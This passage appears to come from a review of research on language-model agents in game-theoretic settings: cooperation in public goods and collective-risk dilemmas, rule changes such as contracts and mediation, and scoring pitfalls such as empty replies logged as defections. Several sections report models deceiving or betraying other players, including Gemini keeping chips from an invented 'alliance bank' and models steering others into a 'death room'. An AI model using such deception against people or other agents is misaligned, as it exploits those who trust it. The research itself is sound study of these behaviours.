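This matters when someone uses the agents to predict what a new rule would do. Suppose that in one population 40% of the players always cooperate and 60% never do, while in another every player cooperates at random 40% of the time. Both populations have a cooperation rate of 40%. A rule that excludes anyone who defects twice in a row would leave only cooperators in the first population but would soon exclude nearly everyone in the second.

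An average over several rounds can also hide a trend, such as the usual decline in people's contributions to a public good. In the working draft *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had six sizes of Qwen 2.5 play by the rules of an experiment with human players. Contributions stayed level or rose at every size, and the agents didn't defect in the last round even when the prompt identified it as the last.

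### Cooperation that ignores the stakes

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested five models in the collective-risk dilemma, a game in which a group must contribute enough to avoid a possible disaster. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the group collects 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, they lose it all with probability p.

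A fair share is 20 units, or 2 per round. If everyone pays it, each player keeps 20. If nobody pays, each keeps 40(1 − p) on average, where p is the risk. These amounts are equal when p is one half, so paying is better for the group when the risk is higher and worse when it is lower. At a risk of 10%, players who pay nothing keep 36 units on average.

In the original human experiment, groups reached the target in half of the games when the risk was 90% and in none when it was 10%. When playing with copies of themselves, four of the five models contributed about a fair share at every risk above zero. The fifth, Grok 4.20, usually contributed far more. The models therefore look more cooperative than people at low risk, but they end up poorer.

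The strongest evidence comes from games with no risk. Contributing in these games costs the player money and helps nobody, so neither caution nor generosity can explain why players do it. The prompt might explain it, because it described the pool as a climate account, said the group "must" reach the target and hinted at an equal split. The researchers therefore tried a neutral prompt, and a second neutral prompt that added that only the player's own cash payoff mattered.

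| Model | Zero risk, original prompt | Zero risk, neutral wording | Zero risk, own payoff as goal | Groups reaching the target, all risk levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 70% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 | 2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 100% |

(The first three columns give average units contributed per player, and the last refers to the original prompt.)

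Neutral wording changed little, but telling the models to maximise their payoff nearly eliminated the pointless contributions of Claude Haiku and Gemini. This comparison, which the Prisoner's Dilemma studies lack, suggests that the same model can behave very differently with this goal than with none. The effect was limited, however, as both models still contributed about 20 units with the goal when the risk was 10%. Only GPT-5.6 Luna adapted to the size of the risk, contributing 7.7 units at 10% and 20.1 at 90%.

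A very cautious player might pay 20 units to avoid even a small chance of losing everything. But when Huynh and colleagues separately asked Claude Haiku, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna which strategy earned more on average, the models mostly answered correctly. Their answers changed with the risk, while their contributions hardly did. Qwen and Grok also kept paying after the outcome was certain. Some of those payments could be due to bad arithmetic, because the prompt listed past contributions without adding them up.

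Average contributions are a poor guide to success in this game. Qwen's average of about 18 units is close to Gemini's 20, but Qwen typically contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. Six players who do this contribute 108 units in total, just short of the target. When one Qwen agent joined five Gemini agents, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, although all-Gemini groups always reached it.

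## What makes AI agents cooperate more or less?

The experiments in the previous section differ in their models, games and instructions all at once, so comparing them can't show what makes an agent cooperate. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues kept the same six models, the same four social dilemmas and the same instruction to maximise one's own points, and changed only the rules around the games.

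The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 (both set to reason briefly), Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. They played the Prisoner's Dilemma, the three-player public goods game, the traveller's dilemma and a trust game with simultaneous moves. In the traveller's dilemma, each player is tempted to name a slightly lower price than the other. In the trust game, the first player has already invested $1 in the second player's business, which quadruples the money. The first player decides whether to add $4, while the second decides whether to share the result equally or keep it. Both end up with $10 if the first player adds the money and the second shares, and with $4 if neither cooperates.

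### Four changes to the rules

The first change is repetition. The same agents play again and again, with δ = 0.8, and see the last three rounds.

The second is reputation. There is still an 80% chance of another round, but the agents get new partners each time and see what these partners did in earlier rounds. This makes defection harder to interpret than it is under repetition, because a new partner that defected last round may have exploited a cooperator or protected itself from a known exploiter. Tewolde and colleagues therefore tested a basic version, which shows only the partner's own past rounds, and a fuller version, which also shows the records of the partner's earlier partners.

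The third change is mediation. A mediator is a program that plays for anyone who delegates their move to it, following a plan everyone can read. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a good plan is to cooperate for both players if both delegate and to defect if only one does. If your partner delegates, you get 2 points for delegating too and at most 1 for playing your own move. If you delegate and your partner doesn't, the mediator defects for you, as you would have done anyway.

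The fourth is a contract that attaches payments to actions. Suppose both players agree that anyone who defects pays the other 2 points. If your partner cooperates, you get 2 points for cooperating and 3 − 2 = 1 for defecting. If your partner defects, you get 0 + 2 = 2 for cooperating and 1 − 2 + 2 = 1 for defecting. Cooperation is now the dominant action, because it gives you more points whatever your partner does.

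The agents write the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposes one, all of them vote for the proposals they approve of, and the one with the most approvals wins. A contract takes effect only if every agent then signs it.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four changes can in principle sustain cooperation. If every player prefers some outcome, such as mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, to a Nash equilibrium of the original game, then mediation or contracts let the players reach that outcome's payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, nobody gains by deviating, and the players would want to carry out any threat they make. The same is true of repetition and the fuller version of reputation if δ is high enough. In each proof, everyone plays their part in the preferred outcome, and anyone who doesn't triggers a return to the worse equilibrium.

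The guarantee is weaker for the versions of repetition and reputation that the models played, because a defection eventually drops out of a three-round record. For short records, Tewolde and colleagues prove only that cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium, which may rest on threats that nobody would want to carry out. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under all four changes, so theory alone doesn't determine which outcome the models will reach.

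### What worked

Every combination of models played three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions. The table gives normalised welfare, calculated from the average payoffs in each game.

| Rules | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
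| Reputation, basic | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, fuller | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

With no change to the rules, only GPT-4o cooperated regularly, in about half of its moves (about a fifth in the public goods game).

Contracts did best on average, but the average covers only four games. Their advantage comes mostly from the public goods game, and repetition did better than contracts in the trust game. With three repeats per combination, small differences, such as 0.83 versus 0.84, are not meaningful.

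Contracts work well partly because a group needs only one good proposal. In most of the games, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70 to 90% of the time. Cooperating is then an easy decision, because a well-designed contract makes it the best move whatever the others do. Mediation requires slightly more understanding from the agents, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even to a good mediator.

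Contracts can also move points from one player to another, which the average payoff across all players doesn't show. In the public goods game with contracts, that average was 1.44 out of a possible 1.5. But Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85, less than the 1 point each player gets if nobody contributes. Claude's average has a margin of error of 0.62, so a few lopsided contracts could explain much of the difference. Tewolde and colleagues say that Claude can be "overly nice" under contracts.

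Reputation was the least effective change in the dilemmas, but the most effective in a stag hunt that Tewolde and colleagues added for comparison. Basic reputation raised average payoffs in the stag hunt from 3.67 to 4.96, close to the payoff of 5 when everyone hunts the stag. Contracts raised them only to 4.33. A record of past cooperation seems much more useful when players only need reassurance than when they are also tempted to exploit each other.

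### When better players become more common

Tewolde and colleagues also used replicator dynamics to simulate users switching to the models that earn more. With no change to the rules, welfare fell from 0.07 to 0.02, because the more cooperative models died out. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it rose to between 0.99 and 1. (They couldn't run this simulation for reputation, where the partners change every round.)

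The same selfish pressure that destroys cooperation under one set of rules can spread it under another. A final score near 1 is an average over the final population, in which the models that handled the new rules badly had become rare, so it doesn't mean that the rules made every model cooperate. GPT-4o would still earn only 0.25 with mediation in that population.

The simulation is also limited to the six models it started with, so it never includes agents built to find loopholes in contracts or exploit forgiving partners. Tewolde and colleagues leave tests against such agents to future work.

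### Do agents cooperate for the reason theory gives?

With repetition, welfare was only 0.36 in the traveller's dilemma, compared with 0.89 in the trust game. The order should be reversed if agents cooperate only because defecting would lower their later payoffs. Cooperation should then be easiest in games where a low chance of another round (δ) is enough to make it worthwhile. By the threshold formula, δ must be at least 0.25 in the traveller's dilemma, 0.5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game, and 0.625 for the second player in the trust game. The actual chance was 0.8, so cooperation could be worthwhile in all four games, by the widest margin in the traveller's dilemma.

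Other features of the games may explain this. In the trust game, only the second player can gain by exploiting a cooperative partner, and the traveller's dilemma offers a choice of four prices instead of two actions. Still, the size of the future loss isn't the main factor in how much these models cooperate.

Tewolde and colleagues also varied δ directly, but only in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The table gives average payoffs, where 1 is mutual defection and 2 is mutual cooperation.

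| Rules | δ = 0.7 | δ = 0.8 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 1.86 | 1.77 | 1.84 |
| Reputation, basic | 1.54 | 1.41 | 1.32 |
| Reputation, fuller | 1.47 | 1.36 | 1.41 |

Changing δ made little difference in the repeated games. This could mean that the agents ignore the future, but it is also consistent with the theory, because all three values are above the threshold of 0.5. A better test would compare δ = 0.2 with δ = 0.8. An agent that cooperates equally often at both values isn't weighing future rounds as the theory describes.

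The results for reputation are stranger, since the basic version worked better when the future mattered less. The scoring may partly explain this, because a lower δ gives later rounds less weight. The first three of the 15 rounds make up 66% of the score when δ is 0.7, but only 34% when it is 0.9. A group that cooperates for three rounds and then defects for the other twelve would therefore have a normalised welfare of 0.66 in the first case and 0.34 in the second, for the same moves. If cooperation tends to decline during a match, a lower δ will produce a higher score even if no agent takes δ into account. Unweighted cooperation rates for each round would show whether this happened.

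The agents' written reasoning looks more favourable. Tewolde and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to sort it into 15 kinds of justification, and the most common were maximising the agent's own payoff and playing an equilibrium strategy. This suggests that the models can produce the theoretical argument for cooperation, but not that the argument caused them to cooperate.

Their behaviour under reputation fits the theory less well. The agents did punish, defecting 80 to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. But they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record yet. An agent that builds up a good record in such a population gets little in return for it. (The comparison isn't entirely clean, because partners without a record appear only in the first round, before anyone has been exploited.)

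### How much the agents remember

In theory, a longer memory should increase cooperation, because it lets agents punish defection for longer. Liu and colleagues tested this with seven open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), none among the strongest available today. Copies of each model played four social dilemmas, three times for each length of visible history. The table gives cooperation rates for some combinations.

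| Model and game | 0 rounds visible | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 47% | 99% | 92% | 36% | 17% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 0% | 73% | 75% | 50% | 13% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, trust game | 0% | 100% | 51% | 47% | 46% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, public goods | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B, trust game | 15% | 22% | 38% | 40% | 38% | 35% |

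In most cases, seeing one or two past rounds raised cooperation sharply, as theory predicts. Longer histories then reduced it in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, a decline Liu and colleagues call the "memory curse". Some of these declines were small, such as Mistral's in the trust game, which was only a few points. The other ten combinations stayed at or near full cooperation. Llama 3.3 appears in both groups, so the effect doesn't depend on the model alone.

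A long history could reduce cooperation because the model struggles with long prompts, or because of what the history contains. To separate the two, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation in the trust game recovered substantially in all five models they tested, so a long prompt alone doesn't cause the collapse. But the models aren't necessarily making a mistake. An agent has a reason to expect other players to keep behaving as they did in the history it reads, whether that shows many defections or 78 rounds of cooperation.

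In self-play, the agents' caution creates the evidence that justifies it. If one copy defects, by chance or because it misjudged the situation, the other may defect in response, and both then see two defections. These soon disappear from the prompt if it shows only the last two rounds, but they stay for most of a hundred rounds if it shows the last 80. Liu and colleagues paired copies of the same model, one seeing 2 rounds of history and the other 80, and the copies that saw 80 cooperated less than their partners. For Llama 4 Scout in the trust game, the difference was 28 percentage points.

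Written reasoning often makes the decline worse. In the trust game with 80 rounds visible, Llama 3.3 cooperated 7% of the time when it reasoned before moving and 100% of the time when it gave only its move. In the public goods game, however, Gemma 3 12B almost never contributed without reasoning but contributed about half the time with it, even when it saw 80 rounds.

Liu and colleagues also trained Mistral 7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits, taken from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rate rose to at least 96% in all four games, including the traveller's dilemma, where it had been 17%. They chose the examples for their style of reasoning and not for the final move, but 98% ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned just to cooperate rather than to think ahead. Matches against a partner that always defects would help distinguish the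 two, because an agent that thinks ahead should stop cooperating with such a partner.

These results are consistent with *CoopEval*, where showing two, three or four past rounds made little difference to the effect of repetition. Liu and colleagues found that most of the decline in cooperation occurred with longer histories, although GPT-OSS-20B's steepest drop in the Prisoner's Dilemma came between three rounds (85%) and five (36%).

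Summaries of past games can also reduce cooperation. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had groups of four models play a ten-round public goods game in which players could pay to punish each other. Some groups first played two short versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and a short public goods game. After each one, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a strategic lesson, which the agents saw in all later games. These groups earned 154 tokens per player in the ten-round game, compared with 212 for groups that had played no earlier games. When the researchers replaced the lessons with generic advice, such as to consider the options carefully, groups earned 251 tokens per player.

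The agents had learned that defecting is often the best move in short games, and they applied this lesson to a longer game with punishment. One agent cited the earlier games as its reason for defecting in the first round. It is unclear why groups with bland advice did better than groups with no earlier games.

### One word before playing

Madmoun and Lahlou also let agents send each other a single word before a four-player stag hunt. Each player gets 10 points if all four hunt the stag. If anyone hunts a hare, the hare hunters get 3 points and the stag hunters get nothing. Hunting the stag is therefore the better choice only if there is more than a 30% chance that all three others will hunt it too. If they decide independently, each must be at least 67% likely to do so.

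In a stag hunt, groups of four different models never hunted the stag without messages, but hunted it 96.7% of the time when each model could send one word. Game theory suggests that messages should help in this game, though not necessarily this much.

The prompts may explain part of the effect. Agents that could send messages were told that their word should help them coordinate with the others, and before moving they had to consider whether the others' words signalled an intent to cooperate. The groups without messages got neither hint. A cleaner comparison would use the same prompts for both groups but deliver random words in one of them.

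In the public goods game with punishment, each player had 20 tokens per round, contributions grew by 60% before the group shared them, and a player could pay 1 token to take 3 from someone else. Allowing one-word messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but lowered average payoffs from 184 to 128 tokens.

Under the game's rules, those contributions alone would have earned each player about 258 tokens over ten rounds without messages and 285 with them. Punishment must therefore have reduced each player's earnings by about 73 tokens without messages and 158 with them. Madmoun and Lahlou suggest that agents who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. Another possibility is that breaking a promise provokes more punishment than free-riding without one. A researcher who reported only contributions would conclude that messages had helped. The payoffs are fairly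 noisy, however. In the experiment with lessons, players in groups without earlier games earned 212 tokens, compared with 184 for players without messages here, under what look like the same conditions.

When the game multiplied contributed tokens by 4 instead of 1.6, messages raised contributions from 55% to 100%. But with four players, each contributed token then returns exactly one token to its contributor, so players lose nothing by contributing and the game is no longer a social dilemma. Madmoun and Lahlou describe the result as optimal for the group, but the average payoff of 480 tokens is far below the 800 that ten rounds of full contributions should yield. Either punishment still removed many tokens or the games were shorter than described.

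### Similar partners, rival groups and visible code

In the same stag hunt, groups of two pairs of related models hunted the stag 52.2% of the time without messages, compared with 0% for groups of four unrelated models. The prompts didn't tell the agents who the others were, so related models may have coordinated simply because they have similar habits. Similar habits help when everyone needs to make the same choice, but they can hurt when agents need to make different ones, as in Mori and Johnson's experiment with a limited resource.

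Knowing that its partner is similar may give an agent another reason to cooperate. Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, your partner makes the same choice as you with probability m. You expect 2m points if you cooperate and m + 3(1 − m), or 3 − 2m, if you defect, so cooperation looks better when m is above 75%. The argument is controversial because your choice doesn't cause your partner's, and whatever your partner does, you would get one more point by defecting. How a model responds to being told it is playing a copy of itself therefore depends partly on whether it accepts this argument.

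Competition between groups can give even selfish players a reason to cooperate. In the three-player public goods game, a player who contributes loses half a point. Suppose two groups compete for a prize worth 2 points to each member of the group that contributes more. If your contribution raises your group's chance of winning from 40% to 70%, you gain 0.6 points on average from the prize, which is more than the half point you lose, so a selfish player should contribute. But the other group's chance falls by the same amount, so the prize can increase cooperation within each group while setting the groups against each other. An experimenter who counts only contributions within groups would miss the conflict between them.

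Players can also escape the dilemma if they can see each other's source code, which Tewolde and colleagues name as a natural extension of their tests. Each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. One program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 2 points. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

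If two programs each cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even when the game is played only once. It is fragile, however, because two programs that do the same thing but differ by a single space will defect against each other. A more flexible program has to work out what the other program will do, and a misreading could lead it to cooperate with an exploiter or defect against a cooperator. An experiment with visible code therefore measures both an agent's skill at reading and writing programs and its willingness to cooperate.

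## What do games with talk and alliances add?

In a two-player game, an agent can only cooperate with its partner or betray it. With three players, two can also join forces against the third. *MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a contest at the NeurIPS 2025 conference that included a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents exchange messages before each round, and then each agent chooses whether to cooperate or defect with each opponent separately.

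Suppose each pair plays for 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and B and C agree to cooperate with each other and defect against A. If A defects against both, A gets 1 + 1 = 2 points, and B and C get 1 + 2 = 3 each. A constant defector never scores less than its partner in the two-player game, but here it comes last. If A cooperates with both, A gets nothing and the allies get 5 each. Either way, B's cooperation rate is 50%, the same as that of an agent that tosses a coin, even though B always cooperates with C and always defects against A.

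Free conversation lets agents bargain, threaten, spread rumours and lie about facts, which a choice between two buttons can't capture. But defection no longer has a clear definition, because no cell of a payoff table corresponds to betrayal and somebody has to decide what the agents promised. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) avoids this problem as Shi and colleagues do, by comparing public announcements with moves.

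### Seven players, one winner

In *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026), language models play a game modelled on the reality show *Survivor*. Seven models take part under code names. In each of five rounds, every remaining player picks another for a private chat, each gives a speech, and a secret vote eliminates one player. The five eliminated players then choose the winner from the last two, so a player who betrays an ally to survive may need that ally's vote at the end.

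Murphy ran 999 games with 49 models. Each model is rated by a skill λ, and its chance of winning a game is its λ divided by the sum of all seven players' λs. GPT-5.5 came first with 5.64, ahead of GPT-5.2 with 3.10. Against six opponents with a skill of 1, GPT-5.5 would win 48% of games (5.64 ÷ 11.64), compared with 14% for a player picked at random. But a model that stays loyal to its allies would get the same rating as one that repeatedly betrays them, if both had the same record of wins against the same opponents.

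In the logs of finals between models from different providers, Murphy found that eliminated players were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist from their own provider (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 11.8). The difference was 15.7 points for OpenAI finalists. It was 3.7 points for Anthropic finalists, but that estimate and those for Google and xAI were too imprecise to rule out zero.

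The players don't see each other's model names, so loyalty to a company is an unlikely explanation. They may prefer arguments that resemble their own. To test this, another model could rewrite both final speeches in the same style, and the same players could then vote again.

Murphy points out that this result calls into question the rating model, which assumes that a player's skill doesn't depend on who else is playing. The effect could be large enough to matter, since one voter who is 15.7 percentage points more likely to choose you raises your chance of winning an otherwise even five-voter final from 50% to about 56%. Eleven of the 49 models came from OpenAI, so its finalists had more chances to meet such a voter than finalists from a company with one model.

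### What counts as a betrayal?

This can be hard to decide, as in one of Murphy's logs. In the third round, a player called QSZX said it wouldn't vote against PXBB because the two had agreed not to vote against each other that round. PXBB voted against QSZX, who was eliminated with three of the five votes, and PXBB later won the game.

Coders could disagree about whether this was a betrayal, though it looks like a plain one. Before the vote, PXBB publicly described its pacts as "guardrails" and not a voting bloc. Another player, XTFR, said that its own pact with PXBB had exceptions for evasive or contradictory behaviour. One coder might record a broken promise, while another might decide that an exception applied. A third might want to read the private chat between QSZX and PXBB before deciding.

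The rules can also force a player to break a promise. Only three players remain in the fifth round, and each has to vote against one of the other two. A player who has made pacts with both must break one.

Researchers need written rules about which words count as a promise, how long it lasts and whether the player was able to keep it. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) used two copies of GPT-4o to judge promises in Diplomacy, a board game of shifting alliances. Over eight games per model, the models' average "betrayal rates" ranged from 35.2% to 51.2%. But failures to act also counted as broken promises, so an agent that offered military support and then forgot to order it would be counted as having betrayed its ally.

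Coders can follow the same rules and still disagree. Suppose two people each read the same 100 promises and mark 10 as betrayed, but only five promises are marked by both. They agree on 90 of the 100 promises, but the count of betrayals is 5 if both coders have to agree and 15 if one is enough. Cohen's kappa makes the problem easier to see because it corrects for chance agreement. Two coders who each marked 10% at random would agree 82% of the time, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

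Model judges can come fairly close to human coders. For 48 game logs in *Lies We Can See* (2026), kappa was 0.79 between two people and 0.71 between people and a model. Agreement also depends on the subject. *DECOR* (2026), which isn't about games, reports a kappa of 0.84 between experts who looked for deception in models' answers, but only 0.55 for education, where the experts found it hard to tell an evasive answer from one simplified for a learner.

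The definition of deception can matter more than the choice of judge. In *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026), four agents talk and then each choose one of four rooms. Three rooms contain food, and the fourth is the "death room". Only one agent knows which room is the death room, and nobody tells it to deceive the others. An agent alone in a food room gets 2 points, two agents sharing a food room get 1 each, and three or more get nothing. An agent in the death room loses 1 point.

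If everybody avoids the death room, two agents have to share a room, and the group gets at most 6 points, an average of 1.5 each. If one agent enters it, the other three can each get their own room, and the group's total is 5. The informed agent can therefore expect to gain about half a point if somebody else enters the death room, while the victim loses about 2.5.

Three judge models labelled the messages without knowing the agents' roles or the outcome, and a program combined these labels with the recorded moves to put each game in a category. All three judges' labels led to the same category in 346 of 392 games. Because of the other 46, the overall deception rate of 73% could change by at most 12 percentage points, depending on whether one judge or all three had to find deception.

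Casey and colleagues count an agent as deceptive even if it only stays silent or goes along with a plan that sends another agent to the death room. By this definition, Grok 4.6 and Claude Opus 5 both deceived in all of their 49 games. In 69% of its games, Grok did no more than stay silent or go along, so its rate would drop to 31% if those games didn't count. Claude Opus 5 actively proposed the death room to another agent in 90% of its games, so its rate would still be at least 90%.

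### Willingness and skill

A low deception count could mean that a model rarely tries to deceive, or that it tries and fails. *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) measures attempts and successes separately. Five players go on three missions together, and before each one, each player secretly chooses to be a cooperator or a defector. Cooperators earn points by helping the mission and identifying defectors, and defectors earn a bonus if they sabotage it without getting caught.

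Propensity is how often a model chooses to be a defector, and effectiveness is how often it succeeds in that role. Detection is how well it identifies defectors when it is a cooperator, with more credit when there are few defectors.

The researchers tested 12 models from 2025 or earlier in more than 1,000 games. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose to be a defector only 5% of the time but was the most successful at it. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the role 80% of the time. If, for example, Claude succeeded in half of its attempts and Gemini in a quarter, Claude would sabotage 2.5% of all missions and Gemini 20%. Counting sabotaged missions would therefore make Gemini look like the more skilled deceiver.

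The measures aren't completely independent, because a model's skill as a defector shows only in games where it chooses to defect. The games had ten themes, such as a hospital and an insurance company. By the published rates, about nine tenths of Claude's defections came from two themes, a fantasy quest and a criminal gang, while Gemini defected often in all ten. Their success rates as defectors therefore come from different mixes of games. Assigning roles at random in a separate set of games would fix this.

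Olson and colleagues conclude that all the models are willing to act unethically. This conclusion is somewhat too strong, because the rules openly offer the defector role and reward it. The moral roles are also reversed in the criminal theme, because the cooperators carry out the crime.

The researchers chose realistic themes because players may feel that ordinary morals don't apply in a game. Their results support this concern. Qwen 2.5 chose to be a defector in 88% of fantasy missions, but in only 5% of insurance missions with the same rules.

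### Winning because others fail

The NeurIPS contest drew 944 agents from 76 teams. Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma, it included Colonel Blotto, in which players divide troops between battlefields, and Codenames, in which they give a teammate clues to hidden words. In the fourth game, Secret Mafia, two of six players secretly belong to the mafia, and the others try to identify them and vote them out. A system called TrueSkill rated the agents based on their results.

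In the final stage, 50.3% of the 882 Secret Mafia games contained at least one error, such as an invalid move or an attempt to protect a player who was already out. Most errors didn't end the game. But of the 130 games played by the top-ranked agent among those built on small models, 61 ended because of an opponent's error and 4 because of the agent's own. Games that ended this way lasted fewer than three turns on average, instead of the usual 8 to 12, so there was little time for deception or detective work.

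If an agent with this record wins every game that ends because of an opponent's error, but only half of the 65 games that run to the end, it still wins 72% overall. The organisers conclude that the Secret Mafia ranking mainly reflects how well agents survived other agents' failures. They recommend reading other rankings the same way if more than about 30% of games contain errors and games cut short by errors typically end before the halfway point.

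The Prisoner's Dilemma had no recorded errors. This is probably partly because choosing between two moves is simple, but the program also replaced every invalid move with "cooperate", so an agent that can't follow the format looks cooperative. The scoring also removed much of the dilemma. Players who finished with the most points, including those who tied, got +1, and everyone else got −1. Three players who always defected would therefore all get +1, the same as three who always cooperated.

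Opponents' failures may also explain part of a result from So Long Sucker, a game that John Nash and three other game theorists designed in 1950. Each of the four players needs allies to survive, but only one can win, so the winner has to betray somebody. In January 2026, an experimenter ran 146 games between Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B, and 16 games between four copies of Gemini.

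GPT-OSS won 67% of short games (about 17 turns) and Gemini won 9%, but in long games (about 54 turns) Gemini won 90% and GPT-OSS 10%. Gemini repeatedly offered to hold other players' chips in an "alliance bank" and then kept them. When playing against copies of itself, it never mentioned the bank and instead arranged for the players to take turns. The experimenter concluded that deception grows with capability, and that Gemini exploits weaker models but cooperates with its equals.

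The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. Long games also give weak players more time to lose track of the game. Someone who played against Kimi reported that it kept making up who held which chips and who was still playing. If Gemini used the bank against its copies in 17% of such games, there would still be a 5% chance of not seeing it in 16 games. The copies' roughly equal win rates don't show that they treated each other fairly, because four identical players would each win about 25% of the time even if they constantly betrayed each other.

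The experimenter also found 107 cases in which a model's private notes contradicted its public messages. GPT-OSS never used the note-taking tool, so this method couldn't have detected any lies it told.

A better test would put three copies of Gemini with one weak model at one table, and a single Gemini with three copies of a different strong model at another. The experimenter would define the scam beforehand as taking chips for safekeeping and not returning them, and count the games in which it happened. If Gemini cheated the weak model but not the strong ones, this would be good evidence that it treats players according to their strength. If it spared only its own copies, similarity would be a better explanation.

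### Records that follow an agent

Most of these experiments test an agent in one game and don't carry its reputation into another. RegenHub's *A public arena for AI coordination* presents the Coordination Games, a project that plans to keep a public record of each agent's cooperation and betrayals across several games and seasons. RegenHub is a cooperative in Colorado with a $50,000 grant from Gitcoin, which funds open-source and blockchain projects. The planned games include Oathbreaker, in which betrayals have lasting consequences, and a trading game with shared resources.

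The project has published plans but no findings. It announced a main event with more than 1,000 agents and $40,000 in prizes, first for late May 2026 and then for June. A status board that RegenHub published before the first rehearsal lists partly different games, and the fees and reward rules were still undecided. *A live public dataset of how trust evolves between agents* promises researchers records of who cooperated with whom and under what conditions, but doesn't report how any agent behaved.

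Such records could show whether an agent that betrays others in one game also does so in the next, but they would need careful interpretation. Registration costs only $5, so an agent with a ruined reputation may be able to start again under a new name. A team could also replace the model behind an existing name, so one record could combine the behaviour of different models. The organisers also want betting markets on the games, which could give owners a reason to make their agents betray someone.

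Softmax, a company whose online arena lists 44 game worlds, has to deal with collusion too. In one of its games, agents meet in repeated dilemmas, trust games and similar exchanges, where fair play earns 6 coins, exploitation earns 10 to 12, and the victim gets nothing. Softmax scores each agent by its median payoff per meeting, so that a few friends can't inflate the score. For example, an agent that gets 12 coins from a friend in two meetings and 6 in six others has an average of 7.5 but a median of 6. A drawback of the median is that an agent that exploits five partners for 10 coins each and gets nothing from three others scores 10, while an agent that always plays fair scores 6.

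## What can make the measurements wrong?

The program that runs a game has to log a move in every round, even when a model gives none. The program in the NeurIPS contest logged an invalid Prisoner's Dilemma move as cooperation. Pechon-Elkins and Chun used software that logged a missing move as defection, and in March 2026 they published conclusions about the strategy of a model that had mostly not answered. They later rechecked the raw replies and issued a corrected version, which explains in unusual detail how such an experiment can go wrong.

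Seven models from 2024 and 2025 played 1,855 games over three days in February 2026. The games included a 15-round Prisoner's Dilemma with messages, a bluffing game and an auction.

### How an empty answer becomes a defection

The trouble started with a limit of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) per reply. A reasoning model's hidden thinking counts towards this limit. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the following happened to Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot:

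1. The program sends Kimi the prompt and asks for a move.
2. Kimi spends all 1,024 tokens on hidden reasoning, so its visible reply is empty.
3. The parser, the part of the program that extracts moves from replies, finds nothing. It reports no error and fills in its default move, "defect".
4. The program calculates the points. If the partner cooperated, Kimi gets 5 and the partner gets 0.
5. The log shows a defection worth 5 points, just as if Kimi had decided to exploit its partner.

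Kimi's empty replies were recorded as defections in 1,498 of its 1,920 moves. They became more common as matches went on, so its recorded cooperation fell from 77% to 5%. The first version of the paper described this decline as "strategic defection timing". Kimi also looked successful, because its partners mostly cooperated and never beat it.

The averages over all models were wrong too. The log contains 4,000 moves from the last five rounds, but 603 of them came from empty replies. The models cooperated in about 3,040 of the other 3,397, or 89.5%. Dividing by 4,000 instead gives the 76% in the log.

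Pechon-Elkins and Chun's remedy is a validity mask, a list that marks a move as valid only if it matches the model's raw reply. They exclude a model from a game's ratings if fewer than half of its moves are valid. But the remaining moves may not be typical, since a model could run out of tokens mainly on hard decisions. It is safer to give a range. If all 603 missing moves had been cooperative, the cooperation rate would be 91%, so the true rate is between 76% and 91%. For Kimi alone, the range is 78 percentage points, which is too wide to be of much use.

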